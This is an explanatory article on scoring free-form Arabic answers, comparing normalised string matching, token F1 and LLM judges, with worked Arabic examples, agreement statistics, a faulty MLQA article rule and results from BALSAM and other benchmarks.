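# Scoring free-form Arabic answers for factual correctness

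## What grading an open Arabic answer involves

Grading a free-form answer means deciding whether a response that a chat model wrote in its own words gives the right fact. Developers use these grades to measure how often a model is right and to compare it with others, and some now also use them in training. Grading is difficult in any language, and Arabic adds to the difficulty because its writers spell some letters in more than one way, usually leave out short vowels, and attach small words such as "and" or "in" to the word that follows. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric language models, reports that more than 400 million people use Arabic daily. The three main grading methods currently in use are converting the text to a common spelling and comparing strings of characters, prompting a second language model to grade, and having people who read Arabic grade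 the answers.

An invented example shows the problem. The question is في أي مدينة وُلد نجيب محفوظ؟ ("In which city was Naguib Mahfouz born?", about the Egyptian novelist). The reference answer, meaning the answer stored with the question as correct, is القاهرة (al-Qāhira, "Cairo"). An Arabic reader would accept all six of these responses:

| Response | Transliteration | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| القاهرة | al-Qāhira | Cairo |
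| القاهره | al-Qāhira | Cairo, with a different final letter |
| اَلْقَاهِرَة | al-Qāhira | Cairo, with vowel marks |
| بالقاهرة | bi-l-Qāhira | in Cairo |
| العاصمة المصرية | al-ʿāṣima al-miṣriyya | the Egyptian capital |
| ولد محفوظ في القاهرة عام 1911 | wulida Maḥfūẓ fī l-Qāhira ʿām 1911 | Mahfouz was born in Cairo in 1911 |

Only the first is identical to the reference answer. The long sentence at the bottom contains the reference answer as a separate word, and the other four share no complete word with it. No comparison of spellings would match "The Egyptian capital" to the reference answer, because a grader has to know which city that is.

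The long sentence also shows that grading has two steps, which *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) separates: finding the answer inside the model's output, and deciding whether it means the same as the reference answer. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. (The Arabic benchmark *BALSAM* (2025) has a separate prompt for each.)

### Why not multiple choice alone

Multiple choice is appealing mainly because it avoids both steps. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) define grading as deciding whether a model's response belongs to A, the set of all correct answers to the question. If A has a single member, comparing strings is enough, but most questions have too many acceptable phrasings to list. Multiple choice reduces A to one option, but it also changes the task from producing an answer to telling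 a right answer from wrong ones.

Chandak and colleagues tested how much that change matters by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions with ten options each, where guessing would score 10%. They acknowledge that a model that sees the question may not use such shortcuts. But in a separate test on competition mathematics, they compared a model's multiple-choice results with a rule-based check of its free answers. Agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and in 85% of the mismatches the model got the multiple-choice question right but its free answer wrong. These tests were all in English.

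For Arabic, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, raise related objections to multiple choice: a model can guess the right option, and the format cannot measure whether it abstains when it lacks the answer. They therefore used a language model to rewrite hard items from existing Islamic question sets as short open questions, producing a benchmark of 3,810 items in Arabic and English.

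According to *Jais 3*, most Arabic leaderboards compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options instead of letting it write an answer, which is a poor fit for models that reason at length before they conclude. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that scoring by likelihood gave consistently and severely lower results than letting models generate an answer, on every multiple-choice benchmark in the study. Likelihood scoring can therefore lower a score while the answer options inflate it, and a reader of an Arabic leaderboard can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

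Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format does not solve the problem either. In the same study, a strict answer format cut scores by 11.8% on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, and by 30.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The Jais team found that models do not reliably follow format instructions, so rigid extraction marks correct responses as wrong. They converted all their benchmarks to free answers, which shifts the difficulty to grading.

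### Correct, incorrect, not attempted

The usual labels for short factual answers come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 English questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A response is *correct* if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is *incorrect* if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is *not attempted* if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it.

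For the Mahfouz question, الجيزة (al-Jīza, "Giza") is incorrect, and so is "Cairo, or perhaps Giza", because the hedge does not remove the contradiction. لا أعرف (lā aʿrif, "I don't know") is not attempted. "In Egypt" also counts as not attempted under the definitions of Wei and colleagues, because it is true and contradicts nothing but names no city. A shorter grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) classes incomplete answers as incorrect and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted, so "in Egypt" could get either label. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has a fourth label, partially correct, for responses that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. Two benchmarks may therefore label the same response differently even if neither grader has made a mistake.

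The third label matters because a model that declines to answer does less harm than one that invents something. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the harmonic mean of the two. Among the 2024 models, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and left 1.0% unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly but left 35.0% unattempted, and it was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with less than 40% for GPT-4o. Grading with only two labels would have shown only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer questions correctly.

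These labels require a question with one answer. Wei and colleagues told their question writers to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Bhatia and colleagues restrict their benchmark similarly, because many Islamic questions have several valid answers across schools of law. Their published example asks when the time for the Fajr prayer begins, and the reference answer is "at true dawn". One model answered that Fajr begins at dawn, "i.e., sunrise time", and the judge marked it incorrect. Another answered "at true dawn", explaining that this is when the dawn becomes distinct from the night, and the judge marked it correct. Both answers contain the word "dawn", so the grade depends on the explanation that follows it.

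Even with good questions, some responses fall on the border between labels. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the original grading prompt ten times on each response, with the output made more random, and read the cases where the verdicts differed most. Some of these responses were correct but added information. Others gave an approximate number (180 stars an hour, where the reference answer was 200), claimed that the information did not exist, or declined so softly that the grader did not consistently count them as attempts or refusals. The Jais team has since made an Arabic version of this benchmark. In the original SimpleQA, 32.8% of the answers were dates and 24.1% were names of people, and Arabic has several ways of writing both.

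### Strings and judges

Exact match scores a response 1 if it is the same string as the reference answer after any normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation rewrites text so that spellings counted as equivalent become identical. Without it, exact match accepts only the first of the six Mahfouz responses.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the response, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

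F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The sentence "Mahfouz was born in Cairo in 1911" has six words in Arabic, one of which is the reference answer, القاهرة ("Cairo"). Precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.29. The wrong response ليس في القاهرة بل في الجيزة (laysa fī l-Qāhira bal fī l-Jīza, "not in Cairo but in Giza") also gets 0.29, because it too has six words, including القاهرة. The one-word response القاهره, which is correct but spelled with a final ه instead of ة, gets 0. Neither metric can distinguish "Giza" from "I don't know", since both responses score 0.

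Both metrics became standard through *SQuAD* (2016), an English reading test in which the answer is a short stretch of a given passage. People who took the test scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than real disagreement about the answer. Exact match was this strict even when people could take the answer from the passage, so it is a harsh measure for free answers in any language.

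An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's response. For factual questions, the prompt normally contains the question, the reference answer and the response, and the judge returns a label. The prompt in *Cortex* is about a dozen lines long and asks for a single letter. Chandak and colleagues stress the difference between judging with and without the reference answer. A judge that sees it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, while one that doesn't has to know the correct answer itself, such as where Mahfouz was born. *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026) describes judges as common where automatic metrics are insufficient, and warns that they may differ in calibration and reward different qualities in an answer.

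The alternative to both is human grading. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *AraHalluEval*, considered existing automatic metrics insufficient for factual consistency, so they had native speakers grade the answers to 300 open Arabic questions. Two annotators graded each answer, and a third settled disputes. Alansari and Luqman stopped at 300 questions because grading the full test set by hand would have cost too much.

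Any grader can make two kinds of error. It can mark a wrong answer as correct (a false acceptance) or a correct answer as wrong (a false rejection). Exact match mostly produces false rejections.

### What a stranger needs to know about Arabic writing

Most Arabic words combine a root, usually of three consonants, with a pattern of vowels and added letters. *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025) lists this among the features that make the language hard to process. For example, the root k-t-b, associated with writing, gives كاتب (kātib, "writer") and كتاب (kitāb, "book"). The two words have the same four letters in a different order, so a measure that counts shared letters would score them as almost identical.

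Clitics are short words that Arabic writers attach to a neighbouring word without a space. *Joint Diacritization, Lemmatization, Normalization, and Fine-Grained Morphological Tagging* (2019) lists articles, prepositions, conjunctions and question particles at the front of a word, and pronouns and negative particles at the end. *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* (Darwish, Habash and colleagues, 2020) gives the example wa-sa-yadrusūna-hā (وسيدرسونها), a single written word that means "and they will study it". Software that splits text at spaces counts this as one word, although the English translation has five.

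The definite article ال (al-, "the") is a clitic, so شمس (shams, "sun") becomes the single word الشمس (al-shams, "the sun"), as in a sentence that *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild* (2024) glosses word by word. SQuAD's scoring ignores "a", "an" and "the", but this rule has no effect in Arabic because the article isn't a separate word. The article also loses its first letter after the preposition li- ("for"), so "for the sun" is للشمس (li-l-shams).

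Arabic is written with letters and optional diacritics, which are marks above and below the letters. In *Do Diacritics Matter?*, Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2026) count nine core diacritics for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, which mark short vowels, the absence of a vowel, doubled consonants and a few endings. *The SAMER Arabic Text Simplification Corpus* (2024) gives the example of درسها (d-r-s-h-ā), which without diacritics can be read as darrasa-hā ("he taught her"), darasa-hā ("he studied it") or darsu-hā ("her lesson"). An educated reader can nearly always tell from context which is meant, but a short answer may provide very little context.

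Diacritics are much more common in some kinds of text than in others. In figures that Inoue and colleagues reproduce, 82.6% of words in children's literature carry at least one diacritic, compared with 5.3% in ChatGPT text and 1.3% in news. A grader should therefore expect a chat model to add an occasional mark that the reference answer lacks, and one such mark is enough to make an exact match fail.

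Some letters also have rival spellings, and digits come in two sets:

| What varies | Two spellings | Transliteration | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alef with or without hamza | أسوان / اسوان | Aswān | Aswan, a city in Egypt |
| Ta marbuta or ha | القاهرة / القاهره | al-Qāhira | Cairo |
| Alef maqsura or ya | مصطفى / مصطفي | Muṣṭafā | Mustafa, a man's name |
| Two sets of digits | 1911 / ١٩١١ | 1911 | the year 1911 |

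Alef is the first letter of the Arabic alphabet, and hamza is a small sign for a glottal stop that can sit above or below alef. Ta marbuta is a common feminine ending that looks like the letter ha with two dots on top. Alef maqsura is a final long "a" that looks like the letter ya without its dots. Western digits (1, 2, 3) and Arabic-Indic digits (١, ٢, ٣) are both in everyday use, and a computer stores them as different characters.

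The sources do not quite agree about whether these variants are errors. *Restoring Arabic vowels through omission-tolerant dictionary lookup* (2019) treats the hamza on an initial alef as optional, though a hamza elsewhere in the word is obligatory. Inoue and colleagues class omitting the initial hamza as a spelling mistake. The dispute hardly matters for a grader, because people write both forms. Darwish and colleagues cite a finding that a third of the words in online comments in Modern Standard Arabic contain spelling errors, and dialects have no official spelling. For *SHAMS*, a benchmark of Levantine speech, Sapirstein, Mattar and colleagues (2026) had a second native speaker annotate text while looking at the first annotator's spelling. The two still differed on the letters of 142 of the 1,881 words, mostly over the hamza.

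### Measuring whether two graders agree

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers have it grade responses that people have graded too, and compare the verdicts. This invented table covers 100 answers, with "wrong" standing for everything that is not correct:

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Judge: wrong | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

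Percentage agreement is the share of answers that the human and the judge label the same way, here 35 + 50 = 85%. If all the human's labels are correct, the judge has made 10 false acceptances and 5 false rejections.

Two graders who paid no attention to the answers would still agree some of the time. The judge says "correct" on 45% of the answers and the human on 40%, so by luck both would say it on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%. Both would say "wrong" on 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%. Chance agreement is thus 51%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible above chance:

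κ = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 answers, the estimate is imprecise, and the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.84.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates, as it does on hard benchmarks. Bhatia and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B answered 13.0% of their Arabic questions correctly. A grader that rejected every answer from that model would agree with their judge 87% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. When there are many labels and none dominates, kappa stays closer to raw agreement. Sapirstein and colleagues' two annotators chose the same diacritics for 93.2% of letters, with a kappa of 0.898, which implies chance agreement of about a third.

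Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement between graders, equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the invented table, it is also about 0.69. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two graders and missing grades. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also count a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers often apply it to the average scores of whole models, which is system-level agreement, whereas percentage agreement and kappa normally describe single answers, which is answer-level agreement. A judge can get a model's average nearly right while misgrading many single answers. In the table, the judge makes 15 wrong verdicts, but they partly cancel, so it puts the model's accuracy at 45% where the human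 puts it at 40%. A constant shift also leaves correlation unchanged. If people score three hypothetical models at 40, 50 and 60% and a lenient judge scores them at 50, 60 and 70%, the correlation is 1, although the judge has overrated every model by ten points.

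## The case for normalising text and matching strings

The main argument for grading by string rules is that they are repeatable. A scorer made only of rules gives the same response the same score on every run. A model judge's verdicts can vary between runs, as Haas and colleagues found with deliberately randomised output, and a vendor can update or withdraw the model.

Rules are also fast and cheap to run. A laptop can grade a million short answers in minutes, whereas Alansari and Luqman stopped at 300 questions because of the cost of human graders. Rules are easy to read, too. The scoring script for MLQA, a set of reading questions in seven languages, is about 150 lines long, and a developer who doubts a score can trace it to the line that produced it, which isn't possible with a judge.

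String rules also avoid favouring the phrasing of any particular model family, since no model does the scoring. However, they give short answers an advantage. In the Mahfouz example, the single word القاهرة ("Cairo") has a token F1 of 1 and the correct full sentence has 0.29, so a model that answers in full sentences will score below one that gives the same facts in fewer words.

Most of exact match's errors are correct answers marked wrong. A response that matches the reference answer after normalisation is nearly always right, unless the reference is faulty or normalisation has merged two different answers. A score of 40% therefore means that the model got roughly 40% or more of the questions right. A judge's score gives no such lower bound, because a judge can also accept wrong answers. But the bound may be far below one model's true accuracy and close to another's, so exact match is a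 poor basis for ranking models.

### Normalising an answer step by step

The reference answer and the response must go through the same normalisation steps, but the output doesn't have to be good Arabic, because nobody reads it. A typical sequence looks like this, with invented examples that each show one step by itself:

| Step | Before | After | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove diacritics | اَلْقَاهِرَة | القاهرة | al-Qāhira, "Cairo" |
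| Remove tatweel | القـــاهرة | القاهرة | al-Qāhira, "Cairo" |
| Write alef without hamza | أسوان | اسوان | Aswān, "Aswan" |
| Replace ta marbuta with ha | القاهرة | القاهره | al-Qāhira, "Cairo" |
| Replace alef maqsura with ya | مصطفى | مصطفي | Muṣṭafā, "Mustafa" |
| Use one set of digits | ١٩١١ | 1911 | the year 1911 |
| Remove punctuation | القاهرة، | القاهرة | "Cairo" with an Arabic comma |
| Split off clitics | بالقاهرة | ب + القاهرة | bi-l-Qāhira, "in Cairo" |

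Tatweel is a horizontal stroke that stretches the join between two letters for appearance. It has no sound or meaning, but a computer stores it as a character, so a word written with it does not exactly match the same word written without it.

With diacritics removed and ta marbuta replaced, three of the Mahfouz responses pass exact match instead of one. Splitting off and deleting the preposition bi- ("in") allows بالقاهرة to pass too. The full sentence passes only if the scorer searches for the reference answer anywhere in the response, but that test also accepts "not in Cairo but in Giza".

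The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI, 2013) published a normaliser for scoring machine translation into Arabic. According to its documentation, spelling variants depend on the writer's habits, so it makes little sense for a translation system to predict them, yet they can change the score a lot. The reference translations are just as inconsistent, so users run the normaliser on both the references and the system's output.

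The script first joins the conjunction wa- ("and") to the following word where a writer has put a space between them. It then calls MADA, a program that analyses Arabic word forms, to convert Arabic punctuation to English punctuation and Arabic-Indic digits to 0–9, drop the diacritics, and correct the spelling of alef, alef maqsura and ta marbuta. English words inside the Arabic text stay as they are.

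Folding letters, as shown in the table, turns every ta marbuta into ha, so القاهرة becomes the misspelling القاهره on both sides of the comparison. Correcting letters instead turns القاهره back into القاهرة. This preserves more distinctions between words, but the software has to work out which word the writer meant. QCRI acknowledges that the script sometimes makes mistakes, but considers them too rare and too consistent to affect an evaluation. That is more plausible for a translated talk than for a one-word answer, which gives the software almost no context.

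QCRI also shows how much normalisation can matter. Its example uses BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the words and word sequences it shares with the reference. One system's translation scored 9.61 before normalisation and 11.93 after it. The share of single words that matched rose from 37.7% to 41.8%, so about one word in 25 had counted as wrong only because of how it was written. With a different dictionary behind MADA, the score was 11.89. This difference is tiny, but it shows that even a rule-based score can depend on software versions, so anyone reproducing one needs to know which versions the original team used.

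QCRI's list of steps does not include splitting clitics, which is the hardest step to do by rule. The letter ب is a preposition at the start of بالقاهرة but part of the name at the start of بيروت (Bayrūt, "Beirut"). A rule that always removed it would turn Beirut into يروت, which isn't a word. The answer would still match a reference changed in the same way, so the rule would cause errors only where it made two different words identical. A segmenter, a program that divides Arabic words into their parts, is safer. Antoun, Baly and Hajj (2020), in *AraBERT*, used one called Farasa to prepare training text for an Arabic language model, because the model would otherwise have had to store kitāb ("book") and al-kitāb ("the book") as unrelated items. A scorer that doesn't split clitics likewise treats القاهرة and بالقاهرة as unrelated.

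### Working out the scores

Suppose that the reference answer is سان فرانسيسكو (Sān Frānsīskū, "San Francisco") and the response is في سان فرانسيسكو (fī Sān Frānsīskū, "in San Francisco"). Exact match is 0 because of the extra word. Two of the three words in the response occur in the reference answer, so precision is 2/3. Recall is 1, because the response contains both words of the reference answer:

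F1 = 2 × 2/3 × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Now suppose that the reference answer is القاهرة ("Cairo") and the response is بالقاهرة ("in Cairo"). The response again adds only a word for "in", but this time the word is attached. The two strings have no complete word in common, so exact match and F1 are both 0. The scores then depend on what the normaliser does with the clitics:

| Treatment of clitics | Reference answer | Response | Exact match | Token F1 |
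|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | القاهرة | بالقاهرة | 0 | 0 |
| Split off the preposition | القاهرة | ب + القاهرة | 0 | 0.67 |
| Split off the preposition and the article | ال + قاهرة | ب + ال + قاهرة | 0 | 0.80 |
| Split off the preposition and delete it | القاهرة | القاهرة | 1 | 1 |

The same correct answer can therefore get an F1 of 0, 0.67, 0.80 or 1. All four treatments are defensible, and readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "F1". Deletion gives the result an Arabic reader would want here, but it would also make "to Cairo" and "from Cairo" identical.

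### Arabic results from 2019 to 2026

*Neural Arabic Question Answering* (Mozannar, El Hajal and colleagues, 2019) introduced ARCD, a set of 1,395 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from Arabic Wikipedia. The workers had to paste each answer from the paragraph, and a model answers by selecting a stretch of the same paragraph. The best system used a multilingual version of Google's BERT language model. On 702 test questions, it scored 34.2% on exact match and 61.3% on F1, and 90.0% of its answers came from the right sentence.

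These figures suggest the model usually found the right place but selected too many or too few words. The 90.0% is less impressive than it looks, since random guessing found the right sentence for 51.0% of the questions in the whole set. Still, even the F1 score shows far more overlap with the reference answers than the exact match score reflects. Normalising letters would hardly have helped, because the response and the reference answer came from the same paragraph and so had the same spelling.

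A year later, Antoun and colleagues tested AraBERT, their Arabic version of BERT, on the same questions. Its exact match was lower than that of multilingual BERT (30.6% against 34.2%), but its F1 was slightly higher (62.7% against 61.3%), and it found the right sentence more often (92.0% against 90.0%). They found that most of the answers counted as errors differed from the reference answer by one or two words, with no significant effect on the meaning. In one case, the reference answer was "In San Francisco" and the model answered "San Francisco". This time the extra word is in the reference answer, but F1 is again 0.8. In another, the reference answer was "Austria is a federal republic" and the model answered "A federal republic". The model gave two of the four Arabic words in the reference answer, so its F1 is 0.67.

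I would give this finding by itself only moderate weight, because the researchers had an incentive to discount the one metric on which their model lost, and they give two examples but no count.

 

The evidence from a model that writes its own answers is stronger. In *AraGPT2*, Antoun, Baly and Hajj (2020) gave their model 921 Arabic questions from TyDiQA, a multilingual question set, without any passage to read. Exact match was 3.93% and F1 was 14.51%. They graded 500 of the answers by hand and found 123 (24.6%) correct. If the exact-match rate was the same in that sample, string comparison would have accepted about 20 answers.

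Three of the correct answers that scored zero on exact match show what went wrong:

| Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Alfred Nobel? | A Swedish engineer, inventor and chemist | Inventor of dynamite, and inventor of |
| When was FIFA founded? | 21 May 1904 | 1904 AD |
| Who is Edgar Degas? | A French visual artist, painter and sculptor | He is a French visual artist, born in Paris in |

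Two of the answers break off because Antoun and colleagues set each response to the length of the reference answer. Normalisation would not make any of the three match, since the wording is different. Part of the gap also comes from a lenient standard. Under the SimpleQA definitions of Wei and colleagues, "1904" would not count as correct, because it does not fully contain "21 May 1904". "Who is Alfred Nobel?" has no single short answer, so it is a poor question for any grader that relies on one reference answer.

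A defender of string matching could therefore blame the questions as much as the metric. Many of these failures disappear if question writers ask for "the year" or "the city" and store several acceptable answers. The MLQA script already supports multiple reference answers by comparing a response with each one and keeping the highest score. However, somebody still has to think of the acceptable answers in advance.

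Researchers still report exact match in 2026. Aliane, Aliane and Semmar (2026), in *AraSSM*, tested a new type of Arabic model on ARCD, following the procedure from *AraBERT* so that the results would be comparable:

| Model | Year of result | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 2019 | 34.2% | 61.3% |
| AraBERT, first version | 2020 | 30.1% | 61.2% |
| AraBERT, second version | 2020 | 30.6% | 62.7% |
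| AraSSM, average of three runs | 2026 | 32.2% | 63.8% |

Fixed rules have the advantage of allowing this comparison across seven years, but exact match does little to distinguish the models. With 702 questions, each exact-match score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the differences in that column may be noise. Across the three runs of AraSSM, exact match had a standard deviation of 1.07 points, compared with only 0.25 for F1. All four models select text from a passage, so their results are weak evidence of how well the metrics work on a chat model's free answers.

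### How one line of code changed the Arabic scores

Scorers written for English need changes to how they handle punctuation, as well as articles, before they work on Arabic. A copy of the SQuAD scorer on Hugging Face does not remove punctuation marks that are missing from an English keyboard, so "Cairo" followed by an Arabic comma does not match "Cairo".

*MLQA* (2019) extended this type of test to seven languages, including more than 5,000 questions in Arabic. The script that Facebook (2019) released with it removes punctuation in any script and has a separate article rule for each language that needs one. For English, Spanish and German, it deletes articles only where they are whole words. The attached Arabic article needs a different rule, which reads as follows in a public copy of the repository:

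`re.sub('\sال^|ال', ' ', text)`

This command replaces every match of its pattern with a space. The vertical bar separates two alternatives. The left one never matches, because it requires a space and the article ال before the start of the text (the caret). The right one matches ال anywhere, so the command removes these two letters even from the middle of a word.

For القاهرة the result is قاهرة, as intended. But إيطاليا (Īṭāliyā, "Italy") also contains the two letters, and the rule splits it into إيط and يا. It also splits أستراليا (Usturāliyā, "Australia") into أستر and يا. The two names now share one of their two "words", so a model that answers "Australia" where the reference answer is "Italy" gets an F1 of 0.5. As a helpful side effect, the rule splits بالقاهرة ("in Cairo") into ب and قاهرة, which raises the F1 of that answer from 0 to 0.67.

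The developers of a later evaluation harness, a program that runs many benchmarks in a uniform way, corrected the article rule in their version of the function. They note in the change log that the correction affects scores on all the Arabic subtasks. Arabic scores from before and after the correction are therefore not comparable, even for the same model giving the same answers. The error may also have distorted comparisons between languages. The best Arabic F1 that Facebook lists is 54.8%, from a model that scored 74.9% in English, and the error could have widened or narrowed that gap.

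This episode weakens the claim that string scores never change, but it supports the claim that they are open to inspection. The fault was in one visible line, and anyone who had saved the models' answers could correct it and rescore them. A reader can also see that the script doesn't remove diacritics or tatweel, fold any letters, or unify digits, so it does much less for Arabic than QCRI's normaliser did in 2013. Low scores from such a script are weak evidence against string matching with a full Arabic normaliser.

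### Where rules still suit the task

In its Arabic evaluation, *Jais 3* still uses rule-based programs to score two tests of whether a model follows instructions. One is an Arabic adaptation of IFEval. It has 404 prompts and 23 types of instruction, and it counts any response that isn't in Arabic as incorrect. The other, AraIFBench, adds constraints on Arabic spelling and word forms. A program can check such constraints reliably because they concern the text itself. For instance, if a prompt forbids a certain letter, the program only has to search for it.

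The team also built a test of grammatical analysis with 1,446 items and a test of vowelling with 1,344, and *Jais 3* reports accuracy for both. A normaliser has to suit its task. In the vowelling test, the model has to supply the diacritics, so a scorer that removed them first would accept any response with the right letters.

None of these tests measures factual correctness, and a response can satisfy every spelling constraint and still be false. The Jais team uses a language model as the judge for the Arabic version of SimpleQA Verified. The team lists normalised exact match as the metric for an Arabic version of GSM8K, where the answers are numbers and can be written correctly in far fewer ways.

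## The case for a language model as judge

The argument for LLM judges is that answers should be compared by meaning, and spelling is only indirect evidence of meaning. No normalisation step can match "the Egyptian capital" to "Cairo". A string scorer also does not use the question, which usually makes clear what a word means when it is ambiguous without its vowel marks.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of forecasting questions, argues that a judge reliably recognises equivalent answers, while string rules produce both false matches and false mismatches. For example, a model may write the reference answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". *Jais 3* uses judge accuracy as its main metric for a similar reason, to reduce the influence of formatting errors. It also uses judges for dialect translation, because metrics that count shared words or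 characters may penalise valid spelling variants. The reliability of judges in Arabic still has to be measured, and *BALSAM* has the most detailed figures so far.

### From prompt to verdict

A grading program inserts the question, the reference answer and the response into a prompt template, sends the result to the judge, and reads the verdict from the reply. The template also contains grading instructions and often graded examples. Most of the template that Bhatia and colleagues used for Islamic questions consists of examples and rules for the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted".

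Some of these rules would be hard to express in a string scorer. A response only has to give the part of the reference answer that the question asks for, so "San Francisco" is correct where the reference answer is "San Francisco, California", although its token F1 would be only 0.8. Numbers have to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is 120k, 115k and 124k pass and 113k fails.

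But a prompt can have bugs too. An example in the same template accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m because the question already specifies metres, which contradicts the template's own rule about significant figures. The MLQA script at least applied its faulty article rule consistently, whereas a judge's verdict doesn't show whether the model followed the rule or the example.

The verdict can be a label, a score or a list of smaller decisions. The judge in *BALSAM* returns a score from 0 to 3 and a short explanation. The prompt in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) gives the judge a table of weighted criteria and asks it to pass or fail the answer on each one, with a reason. The prompt also names the model that wrote the answer. The scoring formula doesn't use the name, but it could still influence the judge, and leaving it out would remove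 that risk. A program then finds the words PASS and FAIL by exact string match, which works well here because only a few words are permitted.

A score for a factual answer can mix correctness with other qualities. The *BALSAM* judge can give a 3 only if the output closely matches the reference answer in content and style, and valid output with extra information gets a 2. Human graders aren't told to consider style, and they give a 3 to an answer equivalent to the reference. The sentence "Mahfouz was born in Cairo in 1911" could therefore get a 3 from a person and a 2 from the judge, although both accept it as true.

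Most developers set the judge's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most probable next piece of text instead of sampling. *Jais 3* also fixes the random seed, switches off the judge's reasoning, uses only open-source judges, and publishes every prompt and setting. These measures largely answer the objection that a vendor can update or withdraw a judge. They don't guarantee identical verdicts, since small numerical differences between computers can still change a model's output.

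### Taking the short answer out of a long one

*BALSAM* uses a separate call to a language model to extract the answer from a response. The prompt contains the task, the full response, and instructions to copy out the answer unchanged and remove everything unrelated. If the response gives several answers, the model must keep only the first.

In one of the published examples, the reference answer is باريس (Bārīs, "Paris"). SILMA-9B, a small Arabic model, answered with that one word. Aya Expanse 32B also gave the right answer, but added that the torch relay in France began in Paris on 7 April, on the first level of the Eiffel Tower, and ended at the Charléty stadium. Its Arabic response has 29 words, only one of which matches the reference, so its precision is 1/29 and its token F1 is about 0.07, compared with 1 for SILMA-9B. Extraction should reduce both responses to the single word باريس,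 giving each an F1 of 1.

Extraction can also make a wrong answer look right. Under the SimpleQA definitions of Wei and colleagues, "Cairo, or perhaps Giza" is incorrect. An extractor that keeps only the first answer reduces it to "Cairo", which any grader will accept. It also removes the extra claims about the torch relay, whether or not they are true. Losing them is acceptable if a benchmark tests one fact per question, but not if it is meant to count fabricated claims.

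### What BALSAM measured

*BALSAM* is a benchmark of 78 Arabic tasks whose organisers keep the test questions secret. Its first phase covers 13 categories of generated text, including translation, summarisation and question answering. The organisers first used BLEU to score translation and ROUGE to score everything else. When SILMA-9B scored far higher than much larger models, they read samples of the output and then set up a human evaluation.

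They drew up to 20 questions per category, 254 in all, and collected answers from 22 models. Three people graded every answer from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (completely correct). That would make 16,764 judgements (254 × 22 × 3), but the true total is probably a little lower because three models did not complete every category. Only 20 of the questions are in the question-answering category, so the results for factual answers rest on a small share of these judgements.

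The team then calculated the Pearson correlation between the average human grade and each of these metrics:

- ROUGE, in the version used here, looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- BLEU combines the precision for single words with that for sequences of two, three and four words. If no four-word sequence matches, the score is normally 0, so short reference answers often get 0 even when the right word is present.
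- BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and then measures how close the words of the two texts are. It can credit synonyms, but it may also rate "Giza" close to "Cairo", since both are Egyptian cities.

The team chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it was much cheaper than GPT-4o, whose scores correlated with human scores almost equally well. GPT-4o mini did clearly worse than either.

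| Metric | Question answering: full / extracted | Reading comprehension: full / extracted | Average of 13 categories: full / extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.339 / 0.807 | 0.318 / 0.285 | 0.111 / 0.326 |
| BLEU | 0.316 / 0.494 | 0.299 / 0.008 | 0.134 / 0.186 |
| BERTScore | 0.408 / 0.852 | 0.413 / 0.268 | 0.184 / 0.346 |
| LLM judge | – / 0.977 | – / 0.931 | – / 0.918 |

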